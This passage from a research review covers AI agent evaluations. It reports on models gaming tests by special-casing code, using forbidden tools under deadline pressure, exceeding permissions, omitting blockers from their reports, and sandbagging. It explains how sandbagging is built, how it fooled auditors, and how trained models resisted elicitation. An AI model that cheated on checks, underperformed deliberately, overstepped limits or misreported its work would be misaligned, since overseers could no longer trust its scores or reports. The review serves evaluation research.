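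In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran newer Claude models on the LiveCodeBench version. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which never cheated in Ozer and Nti's 120 runs, cheated on 39 of 180 tasks, always by adding a special case to its code. So a model that doesn't cheat in one set-up may still cheat in another. Telling Sonnet in one sentence not to special-case tests cut its cheating from 22 of 60 tasks to 1.

Ghosh also checked whether agents cheated after repeated failures. Most cheating happened early, typically on the fourth turn, and in 16 of 55 cases the agent wrote the special case before running any test. The number of consecutive failed tests predicted whether a run included cheating no better than chance. This analysis was also unplanned, but it is evidence against the idea that agents work honestly until repeated failures lead them to cheat. It may not contradict Ozer and Nti's result, because their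 repeated-failure condition also included criticism.

A third study using these tasks, *The Troy Moment* (2026), varied claimed authority and information about what other agents had done, but it didn't test deadlines either.

### Experiments with urgency and deadlines

In *Under Pressure*, Usman (2026) had a very small Qwen model attempt four impossible coding tasks, such as adding up a list of any length in a fixed amount of time. The model then received a follow-up message whose tone varied and was explicitly urgent in one condition. A program searched the model's final answer for words that suggest a shortcut, such as "special-case".

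These words appeared in 3 of 20 runs when the message described a system failure in which every minute mattered, and in 0 of 20 when the message was calm. That difference could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.23 on a standard test for small samples). It may also reflect something other than urgency, because the calm message asked for the most truthful answer, while the urgent one asked for something that worked on the visible inputs. When a message said a narrow shortcut was acceptable, the words appeared in 11 of 20 runs. Permission seems to have mattered more than urgency, though a word search also counts answers that warn against a shortcut.

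*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) ran a much larger test, giving 12 models tasks from 979 simulated workplace scenarios. In each, the model could use a safe tool or a harmful one that the rules clearly forbade. Both were supposed to complete the task, but the researchers made the safe tool return an error every time. The model then received up to 12 messages increasing the pressure to finish, and the run counted as a violation if the model ever used the forbidden tool.

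The researchers ran every scenario with six kinds of pressure, one of which was time. On their scale, the mildest time pressure was a deadline more than six months away, and the strongest was a deadline less than an hour away. The table gives the percentage of runs in which a model used the forbidden tool:

| Model | No pressure | Time pressure | All six kinds of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2 | 12.6 | 10.5 |
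| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 15.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 44.4 | 46.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 81.8 | 79.0 |
| Average of 12 models | 18.6 | 46.4 | 46.9 |

Violations were two and a half times as common under time pressure as without pressure. Average violation rates under the other five kinds of pressure, which included financial loss and threats to replace the agent, ranged from 42.8 to 49.0 percent, so the effect of time pressure was not unusually large.

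The deadline's own effect is hard to isolate. The time messages also described worse consequences and closer monitoring, and they came from increasingly senior people. Pressured runs were also much longer, with up to 156 turns compared with 12 in the first stage, which had no pressure. A longer run gives an agent more chances to break the rule. If GPT-4o had a constant 4.7 percent chance of a violation in each of the 13 stages, the chance of at least one would be

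1 − (1 − 0.047)¹³ ≈ 0.465

or 46.5 percent, almost exactly its measured rate across all kinds of pressure.

GPT-4o's chance of a violation wasn't constant, however. About 8.5 percent of its violations came before any message, 22 percent after the first message and 4 percent after the second. The jump suggests the messages had some effect, but the first message was also the mildest. This looks at least as much like a reaction to being asked again as to increasing pressure, which would fit Ozer and Nti's finding about repeated questions. Sending the same number of neutral follow-ups, such as "please continue", would help separate the two.

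Wording again had a large effect. Pressure alone raised o4-mini's violation rate from 7.8 to 15.8 percent. When Sehwag and colleagues also gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name, but kept the explicit warning about its consequences, the rate under pressure rose to 59.3 percent. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

### When a task can't be finished within the rules

Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, found that agents committed more violations when following the rules would prevent them from reaching their goal. In one example, an agent had to get a user to Tokyo by nine in the morning without booking a flight. It searched the trains, found that the fastest would arrive five hours late, and booked a flight as an exception. When the request had no urgent wording, the agent reported that no permitted route would arrive in time.

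One study tested agents on travel planning, web tasks, tool use and a medical scenario, and measured the share of rule checks an agent passed at each step. Under high pressure, this share fell from 71 to 55 percent for GPT-4o and from 69 to 47 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Stating the rules more prominently did not prevent the fall in GPT-4o's score, and neither did asking it to review its plan for violations first.

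Jiang and Tang conclude that capable models break rules to succeed. GPT-4o's results fit this conclusion, since its success rate rose from 61 to 69 percent as it broke more rules. Gemini also broke more rules, but its success rate fell from 66 to 59 percent.

Urgency and impossibility mostly changed together in these tests. The Tokyo example separates them, but it is a single case. In a further test, the researchers kept urgent messages and tool failures away from the part of the agent that made the plan. With this change, the drop in rule-following shrank from 22 points to 12.5 for Gemini, but only from 17 to 15 for GPT-4o. This test doesn't isolate urgency either, because the planner also didn't see evidence that the permitted options were failing.

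In Ozer and Nti's study, the effect of pressure did not survive correction, but all of the tasks were impossible to complete honestly, even in the condition without pressure. The study therefore measured what criticism or a threat adds when a model already can't succeed honestly, whereas Jiang and Tang's high-pressure condition created the conflict between honesty and success. Both results make sense if a blocked task causes most of the cheating and pressure adds a little more. *ImpossibleBench* supports this explanation, since GPT-5 cheated far less when it had an accepted way to stop without passing.

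A one-hour deadline adds urgency to a task that needs 50 minutes, but an agent can still finish it honestly. If the task needs five hours, the agent can't both finish properly and meet the deadline. The experiments suggest that an impossible deadline carries more risk of corner-cutting, but none compared a feasible deadline with an impossible one on the same task. Until someone does, the sensible precaution when setting a tight deadline is to tell the agent what it may leave out and that an honest partial result is acceptable.

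### How cheating distorts ability scores

Corner-cutting also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR, which evaluates AI models, tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In its intermediate submissions for one task, the model hid code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

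The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored these runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

None of these treatments is fully satisfactory. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks, solves five honestly, cheats on three and fails two. Its success rate is 50 percent if cheating counts as failure, 80 percent if it counts as success, and 71 percent if the three runs are left out. The first figure is too low if the model could have solved some of the three honestly, and the second is too high if it couldn't. The third is reliable only if the model was no more likely to cheat on hard tasks than on easy ones.

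When METR left out the cheating runs, it lost all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, which makes the 270-hour figure implausible. It also noted that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so rewording them could alter the estimate even if the model's ability stayed the same.

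The problem appears to grow with the size of the task. *SpecBench* (2026) measured how far agents' visible test scores overstated the quality of their programs. The 90th percentile of this gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program length. The gap was at most 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines but reached 100 points for some over 25,000. Length is only a rough predictor of the gap, explaining about a fifth of the variation.

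Evaluators who give agents larger budgets for longer tasks need to check how the agents succeeded. A higher score may partly reflect more thorough cheating, as in Sun and colleagues' tests on SWE-Bench Pro.

### Obstacles that models don't mention

OpenAI's later models go beyond what they are permitted to do less often in at least one test. After its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026, the company built a test of whether a model does this when a task is hard or impossible. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without the safeguards used in its products, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

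A model that follows the rules may still misreport its work. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the two models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception".

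An omission like this can make unfinished work look complete. A user might then blame a weak result on the model's ability when the missing file caused it. Extra instructions in OpenAI's Codex harness substantially reduce these omissions.

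## What larger token limits revealed in the UK AI Security Institute's tests

An evaluator can also get a misleadingly low score by ending a run too soon. If a model needs 8 million tokens for a task and the software stops it at 2 million, it fails even if it was on course to succeed. In a June 2026 study, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured how much difference this makes by comparing up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with limits of 5 to 100 million tokens per attempt.

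### How the tests worked

The researchers ran six models, three from Anthropic's Claude Opus line and three from OpenAI's GPT-5 line, on five of the seven benchmarks. These were Terminal-Bench, SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath (research-level mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and a hard subset of HealthBench. They reused results from AISI's cybersecurity tests for the other two. One is a suite of 71 hacking tasks, each requiring a model to find a hidden piece of text. The other, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network.

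A run of millions of tokens doesn't fit in a model's context window, so the harness replaced earlier work with summaries. The default summary in Inspect, the institute's testing software, covers the task, its current state, important discoveries and next steps, according to AISI's *Compaction*.

Unlike Anthropic's countdown, the limits count all tokens, including text the model rereads at each step. On SWE-Bench Pro, the researchers estimate that 250 steps use about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 per step. Most of these must come from the model rereading its own history, because few steps would need that much new text. A limit of 10 million tokens therefore allows much less than 10 million tokens of reasoning.

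On the five main benchmarks, the models could submit more than one answer. In one condition, the harness sent the same acknowledgement whether the answer was right or wrong. In the other, it reported whether the answer was correct, or how many points it had earned on HealthBench, and then prompted the model to refine its answer or "try a substantially different approach". A run counted as a success if any submission was correct.

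One long run gives a result for every smaller limit. If a model first solves a task after 3 million tokens, the run counts as a failure at a limit of 1 or 2 million and as a success at 3 million or more. Averaging over runs gives a curve of success rate against token limit.

### Gains over the usual limits

To find out what evaluators normally allow, the researchers reviewed 61 published sources, of which 42 gave no token limit. Where a benchmark limited time or steps instead, they estimated how many tokens their own runs had used by that point. The table shows how much the average score rose between the typical limit and the study's limit, in percentage points:

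| Benchmark | Typical limit (tokens) | Study's limit (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Extra tokens alone don't explain the gain on Humanity's Last Exam, because models could submit many answers in this study and evaluators usually accept only one. The gain was 15.5 points when models were told whether each answer was right and 8.3 when they were not. The typical limit for that benchmark also counts only output tokens, so the increase in tokens was smaller than it appears in the table. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

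Ordinary evaluations probably miss more than the small gain on Terminal-Bench suggests. That benchmark limits time, from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours depending on the task, and the researchers used the longest limit as their baseline. The median limit is 15 minutes, so most tasks normally end far sooner. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the institute's work on token limits, instead uses a baseline of 1 million tokens and reports a gain of about 25 percent on the two software benchmarks when the limit rises to 10 million.

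### Where scores levelled off

To judge whether a curve was still rising, the researchers measured its growth over the last doubling of tokens and converted this to a rate per tenfold increase:

growth = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

The institute treated growth below 1 percentage point as weak. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, a score that rose by 0.5 points over the last doubling of the token limit was still growing at about 1.7 points per tenfold increase.

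On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, five of the six levelled off between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. On Terminal-Bench, all six were still improving at 10 million tokens, and on the separate hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million. On The Last Ones, the oldest and newest of five models had levelled off, the oldest at a low score and the newest at a high one. Levelling off can therefore mean either that a model is stuck or that it has little left to gain.

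Results on SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern. On FrontierMath, scores for the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off before those of most newer models. That pattern is fragile because each model had at most 120 runs, so one more success between 5 and 10 million tokens would raise a model's score by 0.8 points, enough to count as continued growth.

### Why newer models gained more

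A newer model could score higher at a large token limit because it solves new tasks, solves the same tasks more reliably, or needs fewer tokens. The researchers counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two runs. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks compared. The comparison left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. Newer models also solved the tasks within their reach more reliably, except on HealthBench.

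Efficiency improved less consistently. Newer models used fewer tokens on four benchmarks, but the researchers found no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. These mixed results help explain why low limits can hide progress. A low limit would favour newer models if they mainly solved the same tasks with fewer tokens, but many of the harder tasks they can now solve take a lot of tokens.

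The evidence that newer models gain more from each additional token is weaker. The researchers measured each model's average gain per tenfold increase in tokens, starting from the point where it began to succeed, and correlated that gain with release date. The correlation was 0.94 on the hacking tasks and 0.60 on both FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, but between −0.07 and 0.20 on the other three. With six models, a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.60 would arise by chance about one time in seven. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* also finds no consistent trend in the gain per token, although the largest useful budget has grown over time.

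A safer conclusion is that newer models often keep finding solutions at token limits where older ones have stopped improving. But AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### A constant gain with each doubling

The benefit of larger limits is clearest in cybersecurity. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that, for about 8 percent of the institute's standalone hacking tasks, models succeeded only when the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the limit from 10 to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent on two multi-step attacks, including The Last Ones.

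On the separate tasks, each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points:

success rate = starting rate + gain per doubling × log₂(limit / starting limit)

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time at 2 million tokens and 30 percent at 50 million. That increase in tokens is about 4.6 doublings, so the model gains about 5.4 points per doubling. Doubling from 2 million adds 2 million tokens per attempt, while doubling from 50 million adds 50 million for the same gain.

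This makes comparisons between models depend on the limit. Suppose an older model solves 20 percent of tasks with 2.5 million tokens and gains 2 points per doubling, while a newer one solves 16 percent and gains 5:

| Token limit | Older model | Newer model | Newer model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 20% | 16% | −4 points |
| 5 million | 22% | 21% | −1 |
| 10 million | 24% | 26% | 2 |
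| 20 million | 26% | 31% | 5 |
| 40 million | 28% | 36% | 8 |
| 80 million | 30% | 41% | 11 |

At a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the older model ranks first. At 10 million the newer model leads, but by less than a fifth of its lead at 80 million. In AISI's own results, newer models usually did better even at low limits and their lead widened as the limit rose, so a low limit mostly understated the gap rather than reversing it.

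Low limits also lower estimates of how fast models are improving. AISI estimates that with 2.5 million tokens, the best current models succeed 80 percent of the time on hacking tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rises to tasks that take about 14 hours. For models released over the past year, the fitted trend in task length was about 60 percent steeper at the higher limit.

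The straight-line pattern can't continue forever because success rates can't exceed 100 percent, and it may overstate the gains at large token limits. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) used Elo ratings, as used in chess, to measure solution quality from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Quality kept improving, but at large budgets each tenfold increase helped no more than generating ten times as many independent solutions and keeping the best.

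These gains arise partly because larger tasks take more work. AISI finds that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly as the time a skilled person needs raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

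Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that using more compute on larger tasks should not by itself count as inference scaling. By its definition, inference scaling occurs only when a model's cost rises as a share of what a person would cost for the same task. The distinction matters for predicting whether AI labour will stay affordable. Either way, if an evaluator sets the token limit too low, a failure on a long task may only mean that the model ran out of tokens.

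### Did the models know their limit?

The models most likely did not know their token limits. The study's appendices print the message that followed each submission, which mentions neither tokens nor a limit. The two main conditions differed in feedback, not in what the models knew about their budget. AISI's *ReAct Agent* gives Inspect's default opening prompt for ReAct agents, which asks for the best possible answer and does not mention a limit either, though the researchers may have changed it. According to AISI's *Setting Limits*, Inspect enforces a limit by ending the run and scoring whatever the model has produced, nearly always as incorrect.

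The study tested enforced token limits. The researchers did not ask the models for a particular amount of work, so the results don't show how the amount of work changes with a stated budget.

One long run can stand in for many shorter ones because the models don't know the limit. METR (2026) points out that the two are comparable only if each run depends on the past and not on what the model expects to happen later. A model that knew it had 1 million tokens could plan for 1 million, perhaps by skipping a slow approach. METR thinks evaluators should ideally tell agents their budget, but says it is unclear how much difference this makes in practice.

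Telling a model its limit may make a large difference when the limit is tight. Liu and colleagues' agents solved many more software repairs under a tight limit when they could see how many tool calls they had left, although their prompt also included advice. The low end of AISI's curves may therefore understate what a model that knew its limit could do with few tokens. If so, some of the rise along a curve comes from the model's failure to plan for an early stop.

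### Do models stop before they have exhausted their ability?

The repeated submissions give some evidence about satisficing. A model normally stops at its first submission. In the condition without feedback, it then learned nothing about whether it was right, so any later success came from ability it already had, or from luck. The table shows how far the success rate rose after the first submission, in percentage points:

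| Benchmark | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| Terminal-Bench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |

These gains overstate how often a model stopped too soon, because a model got credit if any of its submissions was correct. A model that is unsure which of two answers is right can submit both and get credit without working it out. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. They may have taken the invitation to reconsider as a hint that they were wrong, as Ozer and Nti suspect models do when someone repeats a question.

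SWE-Bench Pro provides the best evidence of satisficing. Models there settled on correct answers and kept them, so their later success wasn't just a lucky guess among several. Given only a general invitation to reconsider, they repaired programs they had already submitted as finished. Most of that gain came within four submissions.

On Humanity's Last Exam, feedback nearly tripled the gain. The models could evidently find many right answers once they were told the first was wrong, but without feedback they accepted it and stopped. This is still satisficing, though the cause may be that they overrated the answer rather than that they applied a low standard. Feedback also lets a model try plausible answers one by one, although the researchers excluded multiple-choice questions to limit guessing.

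Satisficing can't explain every early stop. The harness ended a run when a language model judged that the agent was submitting the same answer repeatedly. Without feedback, at least 92 percent of runs on every benchmark except Terminal-Bench ended this way. Repeating a correct answer is sensible, but even with feedback, nearly all failed runs on SWE-Bench Pro and about nine in ten on Humanity's Last Exam ended in repetition, after the model had learned that its answer was wrong. In those runs, the model can't have stopped because the answer seemed good enough. It may have run out of ideas or been stuck on an early mistake.

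Dividing the same total number of tokens among ten independent runs, instead of using them all in one long run, raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7 to 60.6 percent. Ten runs give a model more chances to guess correctly, but the gain suggests that its final answer in one long run is a poor guide to everything it can solve. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro the gain was only 2.8 points, and newer models generally benefited less.

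The study can therefore show that models sometimes submit work before exhausting their ability, but not whether a larger stated budget would have kept them working, because no model received one. On most of these benchmarks, raising the cap further would have had little effect by itself, since repetition ended the runs long before the tokens ran out.

### The case for a fixed limit

A fixed token limit makes results comparable over time. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI deliberately allows only 2.5 million tokens per hacking task, which it acknowledges understates what models can do. Without the cap, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. Even with the cap, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks estimated to take eight hours or more.

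A tight token limit can thus separate models that would otherwise all score near 100 percent, but the score then depends partly on how efficiently a model uses tokens. The score is still reasonable to track, as long as nobody takes it as the most the model can do.

Cost is the other main argument. AISI paid about $10 on average for a run with a limit of 50 million tokens, and never more than $60. At $10 each, five runs of all 71 hacking tasks would cost $3,550 per model, before any comparison of prompts or harnesses. A larger set of 21,730 agent runs cost about $40,000, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), and repeating each test eight times would bring that to about $320,000. At such prices, only a few organisations could check developers' claims independently.

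Spending more also doesn't guarantee a better score. The same article describes a web-browsing agent that scored 40 percent at a cost of $1,577 and another that scored 42 percent for $171. This comparison shows that spending is a poor measure of how well an evaluator has tested a model, though extra tokens may still have helped either agent, since the two used different models and harnesses.

One way to choose a limit is to minimise cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose 100 attempts cost $100 in total under a low limit and 2 succeed, which is $50 per success. Under a medium limit, they cost $400 and 20 succeed, or $20 per success. Under a high limit, they cost $1,500 and 25 succeed, or $60 per success. The medium limit is best for someone who wants the work done cheaply, but an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can carry out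 an attack at all should care about the five extra successes under the high limit.

Evaluators can also run fewer repeats instead of shortening each run. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by 57 to 97 percent. Those benchmarks included ordinary maths and science questions, so the reduction may be smaller on long agent tasks with few planned repeats. The tool also requires more data when success is very rare, because even one success may matter in a safety test.

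### Reporting a curve instead of a score

AISI recommends that evaluators report ability as a curve over a range of token limits, compare models at the same limits, and state how many submissions they allowed and what feedback they gave. If the curve is still rising at the highest limit tested, the score there is only a lower bound on the model's ability. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown makes a similar proposal in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* and argues that developers' safety frameworks should also account for realistic use at high compute.

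If performance reliably levels off early, as it did on HealthBench, METR considers a score at one level of spending sufficient for most purposes, instead of a full curve. AISI is trying to define the smallest informative budget for a test by checking whether more computation still lets a model solve new tasks. It also hopes to predict results at high limits from cheaper runs, which would largely answer the objection about cost. Extrapolating in a straight line from low-limit results would be risky, because some curves flatten and others begin to rise only after millions of tokens.

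A curve's shape also depends on the harness. AISI's researchers used one simple type of agent, so a flat stretch may reflect how that agent works, or the model may be deliberately underperforming. A rising curve needs checking too, because longer runs give models more chances to cheat. An evaluator could repeat the tests at a few points with the limit stated in the prompt and a countdown running, to see how much of the curve's shape comes from models not knowing their limit. Better results at the low limits would mean that the original curve had understated what the model could do with few tokens. If the model used more tokens at the high limits and did better, that would be direct evidence that it had been stopping too soon.

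## Telling low effort from deliberate underperformance

When a model's score stops rising as its token limit grows, the model may be unable to do better, or it may be deliberately underperforming. The difference matters because developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs. The two are also hard to tell apart. In a 2025 experiment, researchers spent 160 person-hours examining five models for deliberate underperformance and misjudged four.

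### What counts as sandbagging

*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) defines sandbagging as strategic underperformance during an evaluation, following van der Weij and colleagues (2024). The model must have the ability and strategically suppress it in some contexts, so ordinary failures and safety refusals don't count. The suppression may come from a developer instructing or training the model to underperform, or from objectives the model picked up in training.

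An evaluator can measure one part of this definition, the gap between contexts:

gap = score in the most favourable context − score in the evaluation

The word "strategic" adds a condition about why the gap exists, which is much harder to measure.

A model that obeys a budget or an effort setting can easily score below its ability. For example, changing one word of gpt-oss-120b's prompt, from low effort to high, raised its AIME 2025 score by 42 points. Researchers use a similar method, called password-locking, to build models that sandbag, or deliberately underperform. They train a model to do badly unless the prompt contains a password, then use the password to confirm that the model still has the ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) used such models to test how well further training recovers hidden abilities.

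In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) required the password to raise a sandbagging model's score by at least 10 percentage points without giving any help with the task. Switching gpt-oss-120b to high effort would meet that requirement, since the word "high" gives no help with the mathematics. A score gap alone therefore can't establish sandbagging, or every model with a working effort setting would count as sandbagging.

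One answer is that the two differ in intent. A user who chooses low effort or asks for ten minutes of work knows about the limit and can remove it, so the model doesn't mislead anyone by obeying it. The model would be sandbagging only if it used the budget as an excuse to underperform, for example by stopping early on questions about dangerous abilities but working normally on everything else.

Another view is that any hidden ability matters to an evaluator, whether or not the model meant to hide it. Someone who wants to misuse a model will choose the highest effort setting and state a generous budget. If the evaluator's prompt asked for brief work, the test understates the risk.

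An evaluator choosing safeguards mainly needs to know how far a model's score falls below what it can do. Someone deciding whether to trust the model's other work also needs to know why it fell short. If the effort budget was too small, editing the prompt fixes the problem, but a model that deliberately fails one test may also underperform on purpose elsewhere.

### Five models and two teams

Taylor and colleagues set up a game between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models and chose the tests. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests, without knowing how the red team had trained them. It could compare each model with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model it knew to be honest.

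| Model | Sandbagging? | What the red team did |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, on many tasks | Trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate the 8-billion-parameter one unless it received a password |
| Oak | Yes, on hacking puzzles only | Did the same for tasks that use tools, and added Baobab's habits |
| Baobab | No | Trained it to overuse double negatives and repeat the answer options |
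| Maple | No | Trained it to switch languages while reasoning |
| Yew | No | Padded Llama-3.1-8B with layers that do nothing, so that it looked larger |

The odd habits were decoys meant to make honest models look suspicious. To win, the blue team had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90 percent to Cedar and Oak and at most 50 percent to the other three. This rule probably made the team's estimates more extreme.

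The blue team had three kinds of methods. Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, white-box methods examine its internal activity, and training-based methods retrain the model to see whether it improves. The team could use training only in the second phase, which took 80 person-hours.

In the first phase, the blue team was right only about Oak. It suspected all three honest models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". In the second phase, it correctly suspected Cedar and cleared Maple, but it wrongly cleared Oak. It finished with two right out of five, one fewer than if it had called every model honest.

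### Reading transcripts and changing prompts

Cedar left no visible sign of holding back. One question listed some furniture and instruments, including five trombones, and asked how many instruments there were. With the password, Cedar correctly answered 11. Without it, Cedar counted the trombones as one instrument and answered 8, a mistake that a weaker model could easily make.

Reviewers also suspected honest models of deliberate underperformance. An AI agent that reviewed Baobab's transcripts found its accuracy of 49.9 percent suspiciously close to 50. The blue team distrusted Yew, the trusted model with padding, because it repeated commands that had already failed. The team had expected a larger model to do better. An evaluator who overestimates a model could likewise mistake ordinary failure for a lack of effort.

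Prompting misled the team even more. The team tried worked examples and sixteen system prompts, including Bible verses, and looked for surprising gains. Cedar gained less than either Yew or the trusted model. Honest models also differed in which prompts they responded to, so the trusted model was a poor guide to how much an honest model should gain. An 8-point gain on the hacking puzzles did lead the team to suspect Oak, but similar reasoning also led it to suspect honest models.

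The blue team had done better in a trial game with simpler models. It wrongly accused no models and caught one of the two that were sandbagging. That model, which the red team had trained on the outputs of a model told to underperform, sometimes made obviously intentional errors. Reading transcripts can therefore catch crude sandbagging, but it provides only weak evidence when a model has been trained to make believable mistakes.

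Written reasoning helps distinguish low effort from deliberate underperformance when it reveals the decision to underperform. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined 2,419 sandbagged answers. In 99.3 percent of them, the model had reasoned openly about being evaluated, and replacing that reasoning with clean reasoning restored the correct answer. Cedar's training made such reasoning unnecessary. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging by that model.

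### Signs inside the model

The blue team also used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, to distinguish a model playing an honest character from one playing a dishonest character. Cedar's probe scores were high on many tests, and later analysis showed that they were lower when Cedar had the password. This was better evidence than any transcript had provided. But double negatives also set off the probes, as the red team had expected, and the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on Cedar's scores.

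After the game, the researchers tried adding random noise to the models' parameters, thinking it might disrupt sandbagging before it damaged ability. The best noisy version improved scores by an average of 9 percent where models were sandbagging and 4 percent where they were not. The two sets of results overlapped too much for a reliable test, and Taylor and colleagues suspect that noise may partly reveal ordinary under-elicitation.

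Niyigaba and colleagues studied attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between positions in the text. They compared the same four models when told to answer correctly and when given a reason to answer wrongly. In the second case, heads that normally work together became less connected, and switching off the most affected heads recovered some of the lost accuracy. The experiment had only these two conditions, so it can't show whether choosing low effort would change the network in the same way.

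### Training on one correct demonstration

In the second phase, the blue team repeatedly trained the suspect model on one transcript of a Claude model solving a single problem from a test. One example should be enough to bring out an ability the model already has, but should teach very little to a model that lacks it.

This restored Cedar's performance on every task where the researchers tried it, and Cedar scored higher than it did with the password. The blue team ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking puzzles, but when the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. The demonstration had to come from the test being measured, since training Oak on other tasks didn't raise its hacking score. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't help either.

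The method is much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it, because honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab, for example, gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions, so the blue team kept accusing it of sandbagging. In noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100 percent because the opponent always played the same way, which let them win by copying the demonstrated moves. The team also kept whichever stage of training gave the best test score, which would inflate any model's score.

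The size of the gain also doesn't measure how much a model was hiding. Oak's password raised its hacking score by only 13 points, so most of its 35-point gain came from something else. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers focus on bringing out full performance, which addresses both deliberate and accidental underperformance. They still want better detection, because developers need to know whether models are deceiving them.

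The result comes from only two sandbagging models in the final game, both built from the same Llama model and tested on tasks with clear answers. The models had also learned to sandbag without reasoning about why. Taylor and colleagues place them between models whose abilities testers have failed to fully elicit and models that are scheming. A model that reasons about its situation could be easier to catch if it reveals its reasoning, or harder if it performs well whenever it recognises training and holds back elsewhere.

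Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, built a sandbagging model that resists retraining. The model was asked to find security flaws in code but learned to withhold the kinds that a weaker model usually misses. The original model found 71 percent of these hard flaws. The sandbagging model reported none of them when asked, but they still appeared in its hidden reasoning about as often as in the original's, so it had kept the ability to find them.

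The researchers then trained the model for two steps on the weaker model's answers to hard cases. Afterward it reported 7.8 percent of the hard flaws, compared with 61.4 percent for a password-locked model given the same training. An evaluator who stopped there might conclude that the model couldn't find the rest, but a little more of this training overcame the model's resistance.

This isn't a direct test of Taylor and colleagues' method, because the weaker model's answers were mostly wrong. Finke and colleagues also prepared their model against several of the methods they later used on it, and a model that began sandbagging by accident wouldn't have that advantage. But the result shows that a small gain from brief training is poor evidence that a model can't do a task. Reinforcement learning is also limited because it can only strengthen good attempts that a model makes. *Exploration Hacking*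 (2026) found that models trained to avoid such attempts could resist it.

### Scores below chance

Psychologists who suspect that a patient is faking memory loss sometimes give a test with two options per question. A patient who remembers nothing should get about half the answers right. Scoring far below half requires knowing the right answers and avoiding them.

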